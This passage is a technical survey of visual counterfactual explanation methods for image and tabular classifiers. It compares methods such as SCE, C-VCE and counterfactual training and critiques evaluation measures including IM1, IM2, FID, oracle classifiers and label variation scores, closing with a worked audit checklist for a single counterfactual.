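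Two features of ECED make its pictures harder to interpret. Stable Diffusion receives a text description of the target class, so when it turns an Egyptian cat into a Persian, it may add long fur even if the classifier doesn't use fur. The mask also covers only what supported the original label. If the classifier recognises zebras partly by the savannah behind them, but the background did not help it recognise the original horse, ECED cannot show that the savannah matters. Luu and colleagues partly address the fur problem by making a new heat map for the counterfactual, which in their examples highlights the features that changed.

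*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann et al., 2025) addresses adversarial changes that survive a diffusion filter because they look realistic. Its method, the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), trains a copy of the classifier to imitate the original's outputs on altered training images, including adversarial ones. The copy has smoother gradients, which the search follows through a diffusion model until the original classifier changes its prediction. This is meant to make the search follow the classifier's main trends and skip small local irregularities. SCE also refines the image at every step, whereas ACE refines it only at the end, and it blocks changes it has already used so that a second counterfactual shows something new.

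To test for adversarial results, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of the classifier from a different random start and counted how many successful counterfactuals also changed that copy's prediction. In the table, "gain" is the share of a flawed classifier's errors that disappeared after a simulated user who knew the truth used the counterfactuals to correct the classifier.

| Data | ACE: flip rate | Also flips the copy | Gain | SCE: flip rate | Also flips the copy | Gain |
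|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smile | 99% | 98% | – | 81% | 93% | – |
| Faces, blond hair | 51% | 80% | – | 91% | 98% | – |
| Faces, smile, with a misleading tag | 34% | 56% | 38% | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| Tissue samples | 57% | 29% | 7% | 53% | 100% | 22% |
| Artificial squares | 3% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 96% | 93% |

The second percentage covers only successful counterfactuals, so it should be read with the flip rate. On tissue samples, ACE produced a counterfactual that flipped both models' predictions for about 16% of inputs, and SCE did so for 53%. On plain smiles, ACE did better, with 97% against SCE's 75%.

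The test with a copied classifier also favours SCE, which searches on a copy made in much the same way. The gain is better evidence because it depends on whether the counterfactuals exposed a real flaw. The tissue data could produce such a flaw, since malignant samples all came from one hospital and benign ones from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the hospital. On the squares data, removing the diffusion filter from SCE cut the gain from 93% to 33%, and without the smooth copy the search changed only 2% of predictions.

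Oueslati and colleagues move the classifier inside the generator. Their C-VCE has a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", between the two halves of a diffusion model. To make a counterfactual, the user switches a concept on or off, and the diffusion model redraws the image to match. A classifier's gradient is used only to select which regions may change. On CelebA smiles, C-VCE reduced the L1 distance to 0.0156, from 0.0227 for a version of DVCE that works on codes. Its flip rate was 97.9%, against 99.8% for the DVCE version. A face detector failed on 2.4% of C-VCE's pictures and 3.8% of the DVCE version's.

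The two methods differed much more when asked to add a beard to portraits of women. The DVCE version changed the label in 75% of cases, often by adding an unconvincing beard. C-VCE changed it in 1% and left the faces almost unaltered, because portraits of bearded women are very rare in its training data. Oueslati and colleagues regard this as being faithful to the data. But a user who wants to know how a classifier treats bearded women learns nothing from these images, because the lack of change comes from C-VCE's training data rather than from that classifier.

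### Counterfactual training

Altmeyer and colleagues change the classifier instead of the search. In counterfactual training, the program repeatedly generates counterfactuals for the model as it stands and uses them to correct it. The training objective is

$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E(x^+)-E(x'_{\text{CE}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\ell(x'_{\text{AE}},y)+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[E(x^+)^2+E(x'_{\text{CE}})^2\big].$$

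The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $x'_{\text{CE}}$ is a finished counterfactual, $x^+$ is a real example of its target class, and the energy $E$ is minus the model's raw score for that class. Suppose the model's raw approval score is 2 for a real approved applicant and 5 for a strange counterfactual. The bracket is then −2 + 5 = 3, and training lowers it by raising the real applicant's score and reducing the counterfactual's. As counterfactuals come to resemble real applicants, the two effects balance out. The third term trains the model to keep the original label on $x'_{\text{AE}}$, an unfinished counterfactual whose features have all changed by less than a set amount. The last term stops the energies from growing without limit.

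The method can also account for features that a person cannot change. If age is fixed, the program copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing them, so the model isn't penalized for an unrealistic age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier and under simplifying assumptions about the data, this makes the model rely relatively less on the fixed feature. Counterfactuals should then require smaller changes to the other features.

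The experiments used small neural networks on four artificial datasets, four real tabular datasets and MNIST. The table below compares the results on the real data with those of ordinary training. It reports realism as the reduction in two measures of how far counterfactuals are from the target class, one based on average distance and the other on the overall distributions. "Cost" is the reduction in the distance to a counterfactual when age, or the outer rows of pixels on MNIST, must stay fixed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

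| Data | Average distance | Distributions | Cost | Validity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0% | 34%* | 4% | 99%, 68% |
| California housing | 11%* | 63%* | 44%* | 100%, 100% |
| Credit card default | 10%* | 50%* | −18%* | 100%, 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11%* | 25%* | 66%* | 100%, 94% |
| MNIST | 6%* | −70% | −35%* | 100%, 100% |

Most counterfactuals became more realistic, although the improvement was modest when measured by average distance and clearer when distributions were compared. The large negative figure for MNIST has a standard error of 218 percentage points, so it is too uncertain to mean much. The models also withstood adversarial attacks much better, usually with little loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. The loss was larger on Give Me Some Credit, where Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the original model's accuracy depended partly on meaningless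 associations.

On Adult and the credit card data, roughly three in ten searches no longer found a counterfactual. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that training has removed easy adversarial answers and that longer searches can raise validity again. Counterfactuals on MNIST required larger changes for a similar reason, since small changes were enough to fool the ordinary model. An applicant who would have received misleading advice may be better off with none, but a bank that has promised every applicant an explanation will need to allow for longer searches.

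Training also takes longer, although applying the method only in the second half of training still helped. The results depend on the choice of counterfactual generator and its settings. Protecting a feature can fail. Sensitivity to age fell to zero on the credit card data but rose on Give Me Some Credit, and other features can substitute for a protected one. A lender could use the method to steer explanations towards features that disadvantaged applicants find hardest to change. None of the tests used large photographs, so it is unclear how well the method would work for the image classifiers discussed above.

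### Which model the explanation describes

A realistic counterfactual can hide a weakness in the classifier. Suppose a faint pattern makes a diagnostic model change its answer, but a diffusion filter keeps the counterfactual search from using it. The resulting picture shows a tumour with a different shape, and a doctor may conclude that the model relies on shape and is otherwise stable. The picture accurately reflects how the model behaves with the filter, but the hospital uses the model without it, so the faint pattern can still change the model's answer.

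Checking that the final image changes the original classifier's prediction does not fully answer this objection. In the calculation for ACE, the final change had a realistic part of length 0.1 and an adversarial part of length 0.01. The classifier is about ten times as sensitive to the adversarial part, so each part contributes half of the change in score. The viewer sees only the realistic part and so credits it with the whole effect.

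Jeanneret and colleagues' own results contain a hint of this dependence. When they filtered the pre-explanations again with the full number of denoising steps, instead of the smaller number used in the attack, the flip rate for smiles fell from 99.8% to 93.4%. Some of the changes therefore worked only with the shortened filter that had helped produce them.

In earlier work, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues prioritised faithfulness, meaning that a counterfactual should be typical of what the model has learned about the target class, which may differ from the real data. Their method, ECCCo (energy-constrained conformal counterfactuals), adds an energy penalty that pulls the search towards inputs the model strongly associates with the target class. It uses no separate generator, so it produces realistic counterfactuals only if the model has learned a realistic representation of the class.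 In their tests, the models that learned the most realistic representations were ensembles and classifiers that were also trained to generate data.

From this point of view, ECCCo's poor realism scores in the CONFEX experiments may accurately reflect what those networks had learned, so they are not necessarily a failure. But ECCCo doesn't reveal every weakness. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary can have a weak score for the target class, and the energy penalty then pushes the search past that example.

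Bender and colleagues defend smoothing and filtering on different grounds. They also want explanations to be faithful, and say that a crude picture that correctly reveals the features a model uses is better than a beautiful one that does not. But they take faithfulness to mean that the classifier responds strongly to a plausible change. On this view, an explanation based on a tiny irregularity in the classifier's output would misrepresent how the classifier generally behaves. The real-life frown and cheekbone tests support them, because the filtered search found patterns in the classifier's behavior that also appeared with ordinary photographs.

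This defence works for questions about typical behaviour, but not for questions about the worst case. Bender and colleagues count a counterfactual as adversarial if it fools the original classifier but not a copy. Their test would therefore penalise an explanation for exposing a weakness that only the original has, even though the original is the model in use.

An auditor should therefore run both an unfiltered attack and a filtered search. The difference between the distances at which they succeed is a finding about the classifier. To check whether a visible feature in a filtered counterfactual affects the classifier's output, the auditor can reproduce that feature by other means, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with the frown. ECCCo is also useful, because implausible results may show that the model has learned a poor representation of the class.

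A loan applicant needs a realistic change that the deployed model will accept, and has little use for a list of its weaknesses. Counterfactual training suits this purpose because the same retrained model is used for both the decision and the explanation. Using a robust model's gradient is riskier, since the advice may reflect a model that won't be used to assess the application. With either method, the bank still has to check whether people with the recommended profile repay their loans.

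Counterfactual images used to teach people to tell two classes apart, such as Egyptian and Persian cats, mainly need to be realistic and show the correct class. It therefore helps if the generator adds long fur when prompted for a Persian cat, provided that nobody presents the image as evidence of how the classifier works.

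## Testing a counterfactual with measures the optimiser did not use

A successful search changes the classifier's prediction while keeping the distance small, so its flip rate and average distance cannot show whether the results belong to the target class. Researchers therefore add other scores, but most of these also depend on neural networks, and a generator can score well on several of them by changing almost nothing.

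### IM1 and IM2

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM2 alongside IM1, the realism score in the earlier comparisons of prototypes and ensembles. For a counterfactual $c$ with original class $p$ and target class $q$, IM1 is the ratio of the two class-specific autoencoders' rebuilding errors:

$$\mathrm{IM1}(c)=\frac{\|c-\mathrm{AE}_q(c)\|_2^2}{\|c-\mathrm{AE}_p(c)\|_2^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the picture better than the original-class one.

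On detailed pictures, most of the reconstruction error may be unrelated to class. Suppose that both autoencoders blur skin and hair, which produces a squared error of 100, and that an expression the autoencoder was not trained on adds 3. For the target class "smiling", an unchanged, unsmiling face then has an IM1 of 103/100 = 1.03 and a perfect counterfactual has 100/103 = 0.97, so complete failure and complete success differ by only 0.06.

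IM2 compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on all classes:

$$\mathrm{IM2}(c)=\frac{\|\mathrm{AE}_q(c)-\mathrm{AE}(c)\|_2^2}{\|c\|_1+\epsilon}.$$

Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, found a nearly black image with a lower IM2 than a legible 8, although a low IM2 is supposed to mean that the counterfactual fits both the class and the data as a whole. Both autoencoders can rebuild black easily, so their outputs are nearly the same and the numerator is close to zero. The denominator does not correct for this. Hvilshøj and colleagues normally scale pixels from −0.5 to 0.5, where a black pixel has an absolute value of 0.5, so the denominator is largest when the digit has disappeared. They confirmed that darkening images generally lowers IM2.

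The scaling also changes the size of the score. A digit made of 100 white pixels on a black 28 by 28 grid has an L1 norm of 100 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 392 if it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The same reconstructions therefore give an IM2 almost four times as high on the 0-to-1 scale. IM2 values from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same scaling and, ideally, the same autoencoders.

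### Fréchet Inception Distance

To compare two sets of pictures, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) passes both through Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the network's internal features. If the features of the real pictures have mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$, and those of the counterfactuals have $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

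With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated pictures plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the real pictures form two tight, equal groups at −1 and +1. A generator whose outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gets a perfect FID of zero, although about two-thirds of its pictures fall in the gap between the groups.

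FID also doesn't depend on which counterfactual came from which original. If the real set consists of the originals, a generator that returns every image unchanged gets a perfect score of zero, and so does one that returns them in a different order. A faint adversarial change scores only slightly worse than no change, unless it shifts the features that FID compares.

### The oracle score and the Label Variation Score

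To catch adversarial changes, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed two scores based on additional classifiers. The oracle score is the share of valid counterfactuals $C$ on which an oracle classifier $o$ agrees with the classifier $f$:

$$\text{Oracle}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbf 1[f(c)=o(c)].$$

A second classifier can help test a counterfactual because an adversarial change usually depends on the details of one network, while another network should also detect a real change of class. The score covers only the searches that flipped the first classifier, so multiplying it by the flip rate gives the share of all searches in which both classifiers predict the target class.

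The Label Variation Score (LVS) needs data with several labels per picture. It uses a separate oracle $o_l$ for each label $l$ and measures how far that oracle's output moves between the original $x$ and the counterfactual $x'$:

$$\mathrm{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(x')\big).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical outputs to about 0.69 for outputs that assign probability 1 to different classes. If the probability of "smiling" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37, compared with about 0.0005 if it rises only to 0.12.

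A good counterfactual has a high LVS for the target label and a low LVS for unrelated labels. Related labels need judgement, since adding make-up to a face may properly raise the probability of "wearing lipstick". The divergence is also symmetric, so a high LVS does not show that the label's probability moved in the right direction.

### Three generators on three datasets

Hvilshøj and colleagues tested these scores on three generators. The gradient method follows Wachter and colleagues, with an L1 penalty. The prototype method is Van Looveren and Klaise's. The generative method, ECINN, uses an invertible network that both classifies and generates images, so it can move an image's encoding to another class and decode the result.

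They used three datasets. In FakeMNIST, ten pixels in the top-left corner determine the label and the handwritten digit is irrelevant. The others were ordinary MNIST and CelebA-HQ, a set of portraits on which the task was to add or remove make-up. They computed FID with the 256 features of a small network like the one being explained, because their pictures were too small for Inception. In the table, "distance" is the L1 distance plus the L2 distance, and lower is better for every score except the flip rate and the oracle score.

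| Data | Method | Flip rate | Distance | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeMNIST | Gradient | 68% | 11.6 | 1.22 | 0.49 | 252.5 | 88% |
| | Prototype | 84% | 47.4 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 310.0 | 56% |
| | Generative | 100% | 6.8 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 99.98% |
| MNIST, −0.5 to 0.5 | Gradient | – | 16.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.23 | 73.38% |
| | Prototype | – | 42.8 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.43 | 37.71% |
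| | Generative | – | 99.2 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.73 | 93.13% |
| MNIST, 0 to 1 | Gradient | – | 16.1 | 1.06 | 2.46 | 24.92 | 48.25% |
| | Prototype | – | 42.8 | 1.04 | 1.94 | 173.82 | 38.53% |
| | Generative | – | 99.2 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 37.89 | 91.92% |
| CelebA-HQ | Gradient | 96% | 147 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.59 | 82.82% |
| | Prototype | 81% | 344 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.08 | 32.84% |
| | Generative | 99% | 684 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.35 | 89.91% |

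On FakeMNIST, the generative method ranks first on every score because it changed the corner pixels and left the digit alone, while the other two methods altered the digits. This difference is visible in the LVS for the digit labels, which was zero for the generative method.

The scores disagree on MNIST. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the gradient method beats the generative one on FID, 24.92 to 37.89, but only 48.25% of its valid counterfactuals convinced the oracle, against 91.92% for the generative method. Someone looking at the gradient method's digits has trouble telling which class they are supposed to show. (Hvilshøj and colleagues write that the prototype method also beat the generative one on FID, but their own figures show the reverse.)

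On the portraits, FID ranks the generative method first, which matches how the pictures look. IM1 and IM2 barely separate the three methods, and both rank the generative method last. IM1 ranges from 0.98 to 1.03, about what we would expect if blurred detail accounts for most of the error. On MNIST, IM1 distinguishes the generative method from the other two, but the gradient and prototype methods both score 0.99. This supports the earlier suspicion about IM1 in Schut and colleagues' comparison.

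Individual IM1 values are less reliable than averages. In one example, a handwritten 1 had two counterfactuals, a 7 and a 0, that looked equally realistic, but the IM1 for the 7 was twice as good. Hvilshøj and colleagues suspect that the extra white pixels in the 0 produced a larger error.

A serious limitation of the comparison of generators is that the gradient and prototype methods explained the same convolutional network, while the generative method explained its own invertible network. Some of the generative method's advantage may therefore come from its classifier having learned more realistic classes. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they were testing scores rather than looking for the best generator.

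The oracle results also depend on which oracle is used. The two MNIST blocks contain the same counterfactuals, but when the pixels are rescaled and the oracle retrained, the gradient method's oracle score falls from 73% to 48%, while the generative method's changes by about one point. The ranking also held when the test was repeated with ten oracles trained from different random weights, but all ten had the same architecture.

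### Robust FID

FID is insensitive to small changes, but its more basic weakness is that an optimiser can attack Inception like any other classifier. In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) adjusted each image of random noise for 100 steps to match its Inception features to those of a real ImageNet photograph. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 1.05. In the opposite attack, they changed each pixel of real photographs by at most 0.01, too little to see, and FID rose from 0 to about 7,900.

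Their robust FID replaces Inception with a version trained on adversarial examples. The figures below use the more robust of the two networks they trained. For the altered photographs, they optimised a new attack against each network.

| Comparison | Ordinary FID | Robust FID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, before and after an invisible change | 7,929 | 4.5 |
| Real faces and faces drawn by the generator StyleGAN2 | 2.65 | 113.8 |

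Ordinary and robust FID have different scales, so 7,929 and 4.5 do not by themselves show a 1,800-fold improvement. The order of the rows is better evidence, although the rows use different datasets. Ordinary FID is far lower between generated and real faces than between photographs and nearly identical copies of them, and robust FID reverses that order. Robust FID also rises steadily with the amount of noise or blur added to the photographs.

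A robust metric can still give cleaner images a worse score. StyleGAN2 has a setting that reduces variety to produce faces with fewer visible artefacts. Alfarra and colleagues object that ordinary FID scores these cleaner faces worse, but robust FID does too, at 119.9 for the cleaner faces and 113.8 for the more varied ones. Both versions measure variety as well as quality, so these rankings are not necessarily mistakes.

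Image processing can affect FID too. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, 2022) reports that compressing generated pictures can improve their FID if the real training pictures were also compressed. Comparing two generators' scores therefore requires using the same file format and resizing code for both.

Robust FID prevents one kind of exploitation in counterfactual generation but not others. It still does not compare each counterfactual with its original, and an unchanged set of pictures still scores zero, the best possible score. A handwritten 8 without its tail is also a realistic picture, even though a classifier misreads it. A set-level realism score therefore needs to be used with an oracle or an LVS.

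### Oracles that fail

On the portraits, the oracle gave the same class as the classifier for 82.82% of the gradient method's valid counterfactuals, although the method's changes were tiny. A 64 by 64 colour picture contains 12,288 numbers, so a distance of 147 means that each number changed by about 1% of its range on average. The oracle had the same architecture as the classifier but different starting weights, and the attack on the classifier evidently transferred to it.

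In the 10,000-pixel portrait example, the part of the weights outside the data has length 0.995 and the part inside has length 0.1, so whether an attack transfers depends on the outside part. Suppose the oracle has the same inside part as the classifier. If their outside parts are unrelated, an adversarial edit that raises the classifier's score by 1 raises the oracle's by only 0.01, and the oracle rejects the picture. If their outside parts have a correlation of 0.8, the oracle's score rises by about 0.80, which may well change its label.

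Shared architecture, training images and training settings could all produce such a correlation. An oracle with a different architecture is therefore a stricter test than a second copy of the same network, and a robust oracle is stricter still. The stricter test matters most when the search pushes the prediction far past the decision boundary, because that makes transfer more likely.

The labels used to train the second network also matter. Bender and colleagues train theirs to imitate the original classifier, so it inherits what the original has learned, including mistakes. On portraits where a tag in the corner tended to accompany smiles, the diffusion method DiME flipped the classifier in 88.5% of cases, but only 12.4% of those pictures also flipped the copy. Most of DiME's changes therefore depended on the original classifier's particular weights. But a picture that altered only the tag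 could have flipped both networks without adding a smile. An oracle trained on correctly labelled portraits, with no link between tags and smiles, should not be flipped by that picture.

An auditor can learn more by using both kinds of network.

| Imitating copy | Oracle trained on true labels | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old label | Keeps the old label | Adversarial change specific to one set of weights |
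| Gives the target label | Keeps the old label | A flaw that the classifier learned from its data |
| Gives the target label | Gives the target label | A real change of class, or an attack that transfers |

*Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, by Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues (2025), describes a case where an oracle ranked two generators in the wrong order. The researchers simulated brain scans for 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation in one region, so the correct counterfactual was known exactly. They then tested how well two generators, MACAW and HVAE, could add the deformation to scans that lacked it. The oracle detected the deformation in all the correct scans, in 98.0% of MACAW's and in 83.9% of HVAE's.

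Comparison with the correct scans favoured HVAE. If $z$ is the correct change to a scan and $\tilde z$ is the generator's change, Stanley and colleagues define effectiveness $E$ and amplification $A$ as

$$E=\frac{\tilde z\cdot z}{\|z\|_2^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\|\tilde z\|_2^2-(E\|z\|_2)^2}.$$

$E$ is the share of the correct change that the generator made, and $A$ is the size of its other changes. If the correct change to a two-pixel scan is (10, 0) and the generator makes the change (9, 3), then $E$ is 0.9 and $A$ is 3. $E$ was close to 1 for most of HVAE's results, but it varied more for MACAW's, which also had more unwanted changes across the brain. The oracle still accepted many of MACAW's scans, and it rejected some of HVAE's in which the deformation was almost exactly right.

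An adversarial change would be obvious because its effectiveness would be near zero on these measures. But the measures require a correct counterfactual for each input, which real patients and loan applicants do not have. A simulated dataset is therefore useful for testing a generator and its oracle before using either on real cases. The measures also compare pixels position by position, so they would penalise a correct deformation that was slightly out of place.

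### Attribute amplification

A generator tuned against a classifier can also exaggerate attributes in the images it produces. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, found this in a model that redraws chest X-rays to show the same patient with a different sex, race or disease status. After ordinary training, the model often ignored the requested change, so its developers had tuned it against classifiers that predicted each attribute. This made the requested changes appear, but it also exaggerated attributes that nobody had asked to change, which Xia and colleagues call attribute amplification.

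The table gives the AUC of classifiers trained on real X-rays. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random case with the attribute than to a random case without it. The disease is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| Requested change | Attribute measured | Real X-rays | No tuning | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Disease | 94.2% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 94.5% |
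| Disease | Race | 93.8% | 93.7% | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| Disease | Disease | 94.2% | 70.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% |

When tuning used hard labels, which are always 0 or 1, changing a patient's sex made the disease status easier to read than it is in real X-rays. For example, a classifier might give a real X-ray with mild effusion a probability of 0.65. The hard label is 1, so tuning rewards the generator for adding signs of effusion until the probability approaches 1, even when the request concerned only sex. For every attribute that should stay the same, Xia and colleagues replaced the hard label with the classifier's output on the original X-ray, which is 0.65 for effusion in this example. This removed most of the unwanted change. The requested attribute still had a hard label, and its AUC of 98.1% remained above the level for real X-rays.

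Checking labels would miss amplification, because the X-ray shows effusion both before and after. The LVS can detect it. If the probability of effusion rises from 0.65 to 0.95, the divergence is about 0.08.

Exaggerated images also make poor training data. Xia and colleagues trained a sex classifier only on sex-changed X-rays. Its AUC on real X-rays was 79.6% with hard labels and 90.0% with soft labels, compared with 99.6% for a classifier trained on real X-rays.

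Amplification can occur without tuning against a classifier. Diffusion models often use a guidance setting to strengthen the requested features, and *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that using a single setting for all attributes can also strengthen those that should stay fixed. To avoid this, it uses a separate setting for each group of attributes.

Xia and colleagues' results suggest computing every score on real cases of the target class first, as a precaution. A counterfactual that scores far above those real cases is suspicious, even though it would top a leaderboard.

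### Goodhart's law

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) connects this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The paper studies systems that answer questions and point to the sentences that support the answer. A public leaderboard ranks these systems by a score for how closely their answers and supporting sentences match human-made ones.

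Seventy-five crowdworkers judged ten systems from the leaderboard and five artificial ones, with five people per system and 25 questions each. Most correlations between the automatic scores and human judgements were below 0.5. With the systems ordered by submission date and taken one year at a time, the correlation between the leaderboard score and human ratings fell from moderately positive to weak, and in some cases to below zero.

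The decline fits Goodhart's law, but the study included only ten real systems, so each one-year window contains few of them and a couple of unusual ones could produce the same trend. The study also did not involve counterfactuals. The weak correlations are more convincing because Schuff and colleagues cite earlier work on written explanations that found similar results. In one such study, the best of 11 automatic scores correlated at 0.39 with human ratings, while two human ratings correlated at 0.82 with each other.

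A developer can optimise for a score that isn't in any objective by using it to select results. Suppose a developer runs the search 50 times with different random starts, gets an adversarial picture each time, and keeps one that passes an oracle. If each picture independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Choosing settings or published examples by their oracle score has a similar effect. A developer who uses an oracle for such choices needs a different one for the final test, which must not have been used for any of them.

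### Studies with people

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2023), Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit images that a classifier had got wrong, then compared their edits with those of counterfactual methods. People made larger, more meaningful changes than the methods did, bringing the image closer to a typical member of the other class. This suggests that closeness to a prototype is a better criterion than minimal distance, at least for modelling how people would edit an image.

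Kuhl and colleagues reported contrary evidence in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022). Their participants played a game in which they had to work out how to feed a group of aliens, with counterfactuals as feedback. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals learned better than those who saw counterfactuals chosen to be plausible according to the data. The two groups did not differ in how they rated the experience.

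The two findings are compatible. The game had a few features that players could read directly, so they could easily learn from a short list of changes. In an image, the closest change may be a pattern that nobody can interpret. The tasks also differed, since Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce a counterfactual, while Kuhl and colleagues tested what people learned from one. Neither result means that a realism score can replace a test on the intended task.

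Kuhl and colleagues' survey result is also a reason for caution about ratings. Schuff and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another. A more useful test of a classifier explanation is to show people some counterfactuals and then ask them to predict the classifier's output on new inputs. Viewers who check the class of a picture should not know the generator's target label.

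### Stability under small changes to the input

Two applicants with nearly identical files would expect similar advice. A stability test makes small changes to the original input, repeats the search and compares the results. Bilkhoo and colleagues include such stability among the desirable properties of counterfactuals.

Different answers do not necessarily mean that something is wrong. Suppose an applicant has an income of £34,000 and savings of £7,000, and the bank would approve her with either an income of £40,000 or savings of £10,000. Under the L1 distance divided by the median absolute deviations from the earlier loan table (6 for income and 3 for savings, in thousands of pounds), both changes have a distance of 1. If she earns £100 more, the income change is nearer, and if she earns £100 less, the savings change is. The advice changes, but the distance stays close to 1 and both answers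 are sound, so the bank could give her both.

A sudden fall in distance is more worrying. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and colleagues trained models so that a counterfactual search from an applicant's real file ended at a distant counterfactual, while a search from a slightly altered file found a much closer one. The training placed local minima where they would divert gradient descent. A dishonest lender could apply the favourable alteration to only one group's files. An auditor who ran the search on the real files would find similar distances for every group and conclude that the model was fair.

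Random alterations may miss the one that the model was trained to respond to, so passing a stability test does not rule out manipulation. For a small model on tabular data, an exact solver is safer. It finds the nearest approved input wherever the search starts, so it cannot get stuck at a local minimum and miss a smaller change.

Researchers also commonly add noise to the counterfactual and check that the prediction holds. This test removes results that barely cross the boundary, but it does little against adversarial examples. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel shifts the portrait classifier's score by only about 0.01, so an adversarial portrait with a score 0.05 past the boundary will almost always keep its label.

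### Checking one counterfactual in order

Suppose a search through a generator's codes has changed an unsmiling portrait so that the classifier labels it "smiling". Before looking at the result, the auditor sets a pass mark for each check, using real portraits where possible. For example, she has the generator encode and redraw a set of portraits without requesting any change, and finds that the divergence for labels such as "young" and "wearing glasses" is below 0.02 in 95% of cases (these numbers are invented). She also confirms that both oracles and a panel of viewers recognise real smiles. She then starts with the checks that take the least effort and leaves the viewers until last.

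| Check | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classifier's probability of "smiling" on the saved image file | At least 0.5 | 0.97 | Pass |
| 2. L2 distance from the original | Below 31, the distance to the nearest real smiling portrait | 9 | Pass |
| 3. Probability from an oracle with the classifier's architecture | At least 0.5 | 0.88 | Pass |
| 4. Probability from an oracle with a different architecture | At least 0.5 | 0.31 | Fail |
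| 5. Largest divergence for an unrelated label | At most 0.02 | 0.08, for "young" | Fail |
| 6. Largest distance divided by smallest, over 20 searches from slightly altered originals | At most 1.5 | 1.2 | Pass |
| 7. Viewers who say the person is smiling, without knowing the target | At least 16 of 20 | 6 | Fail |

FID and IM1 are missing because FID needs a set of pictures and IM1 is unreliable for a single one. An auditor with a few hundred counterfactuals from the same generator could add robust FID, computed against real smiling portraits other than the originals, and the semantic margin, computed with a network the search did not use.

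On the first three checks alone, the portrait would look like a success, and it would count as one in a paper that reported only a flip rate, a distance and one oracle. The fourth check shows that the agreement between similar networks was misleading. An auditor who only has to accept or reject the picture can stop there without paying to recruit viewers. The stability result is not a reason to accept the picture, because a search can find the same kind of adversarial change every time.

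In the fifth check, the oracle's probability of "young" rose from 0.65 to 0.95, so the search seems to have made the face younger instead of making it smile. The generator may link youth with smiling, or the classifier may use youth as evidence of a smile. To find out which, the auditor can run the classifier on real photographs of unsmiling people of different ages. If it labels 30% of the younger people and 5% of the older ones as smiling, the portrait has revealed a real fault in the classifier, even though it fails as an example of a smile.
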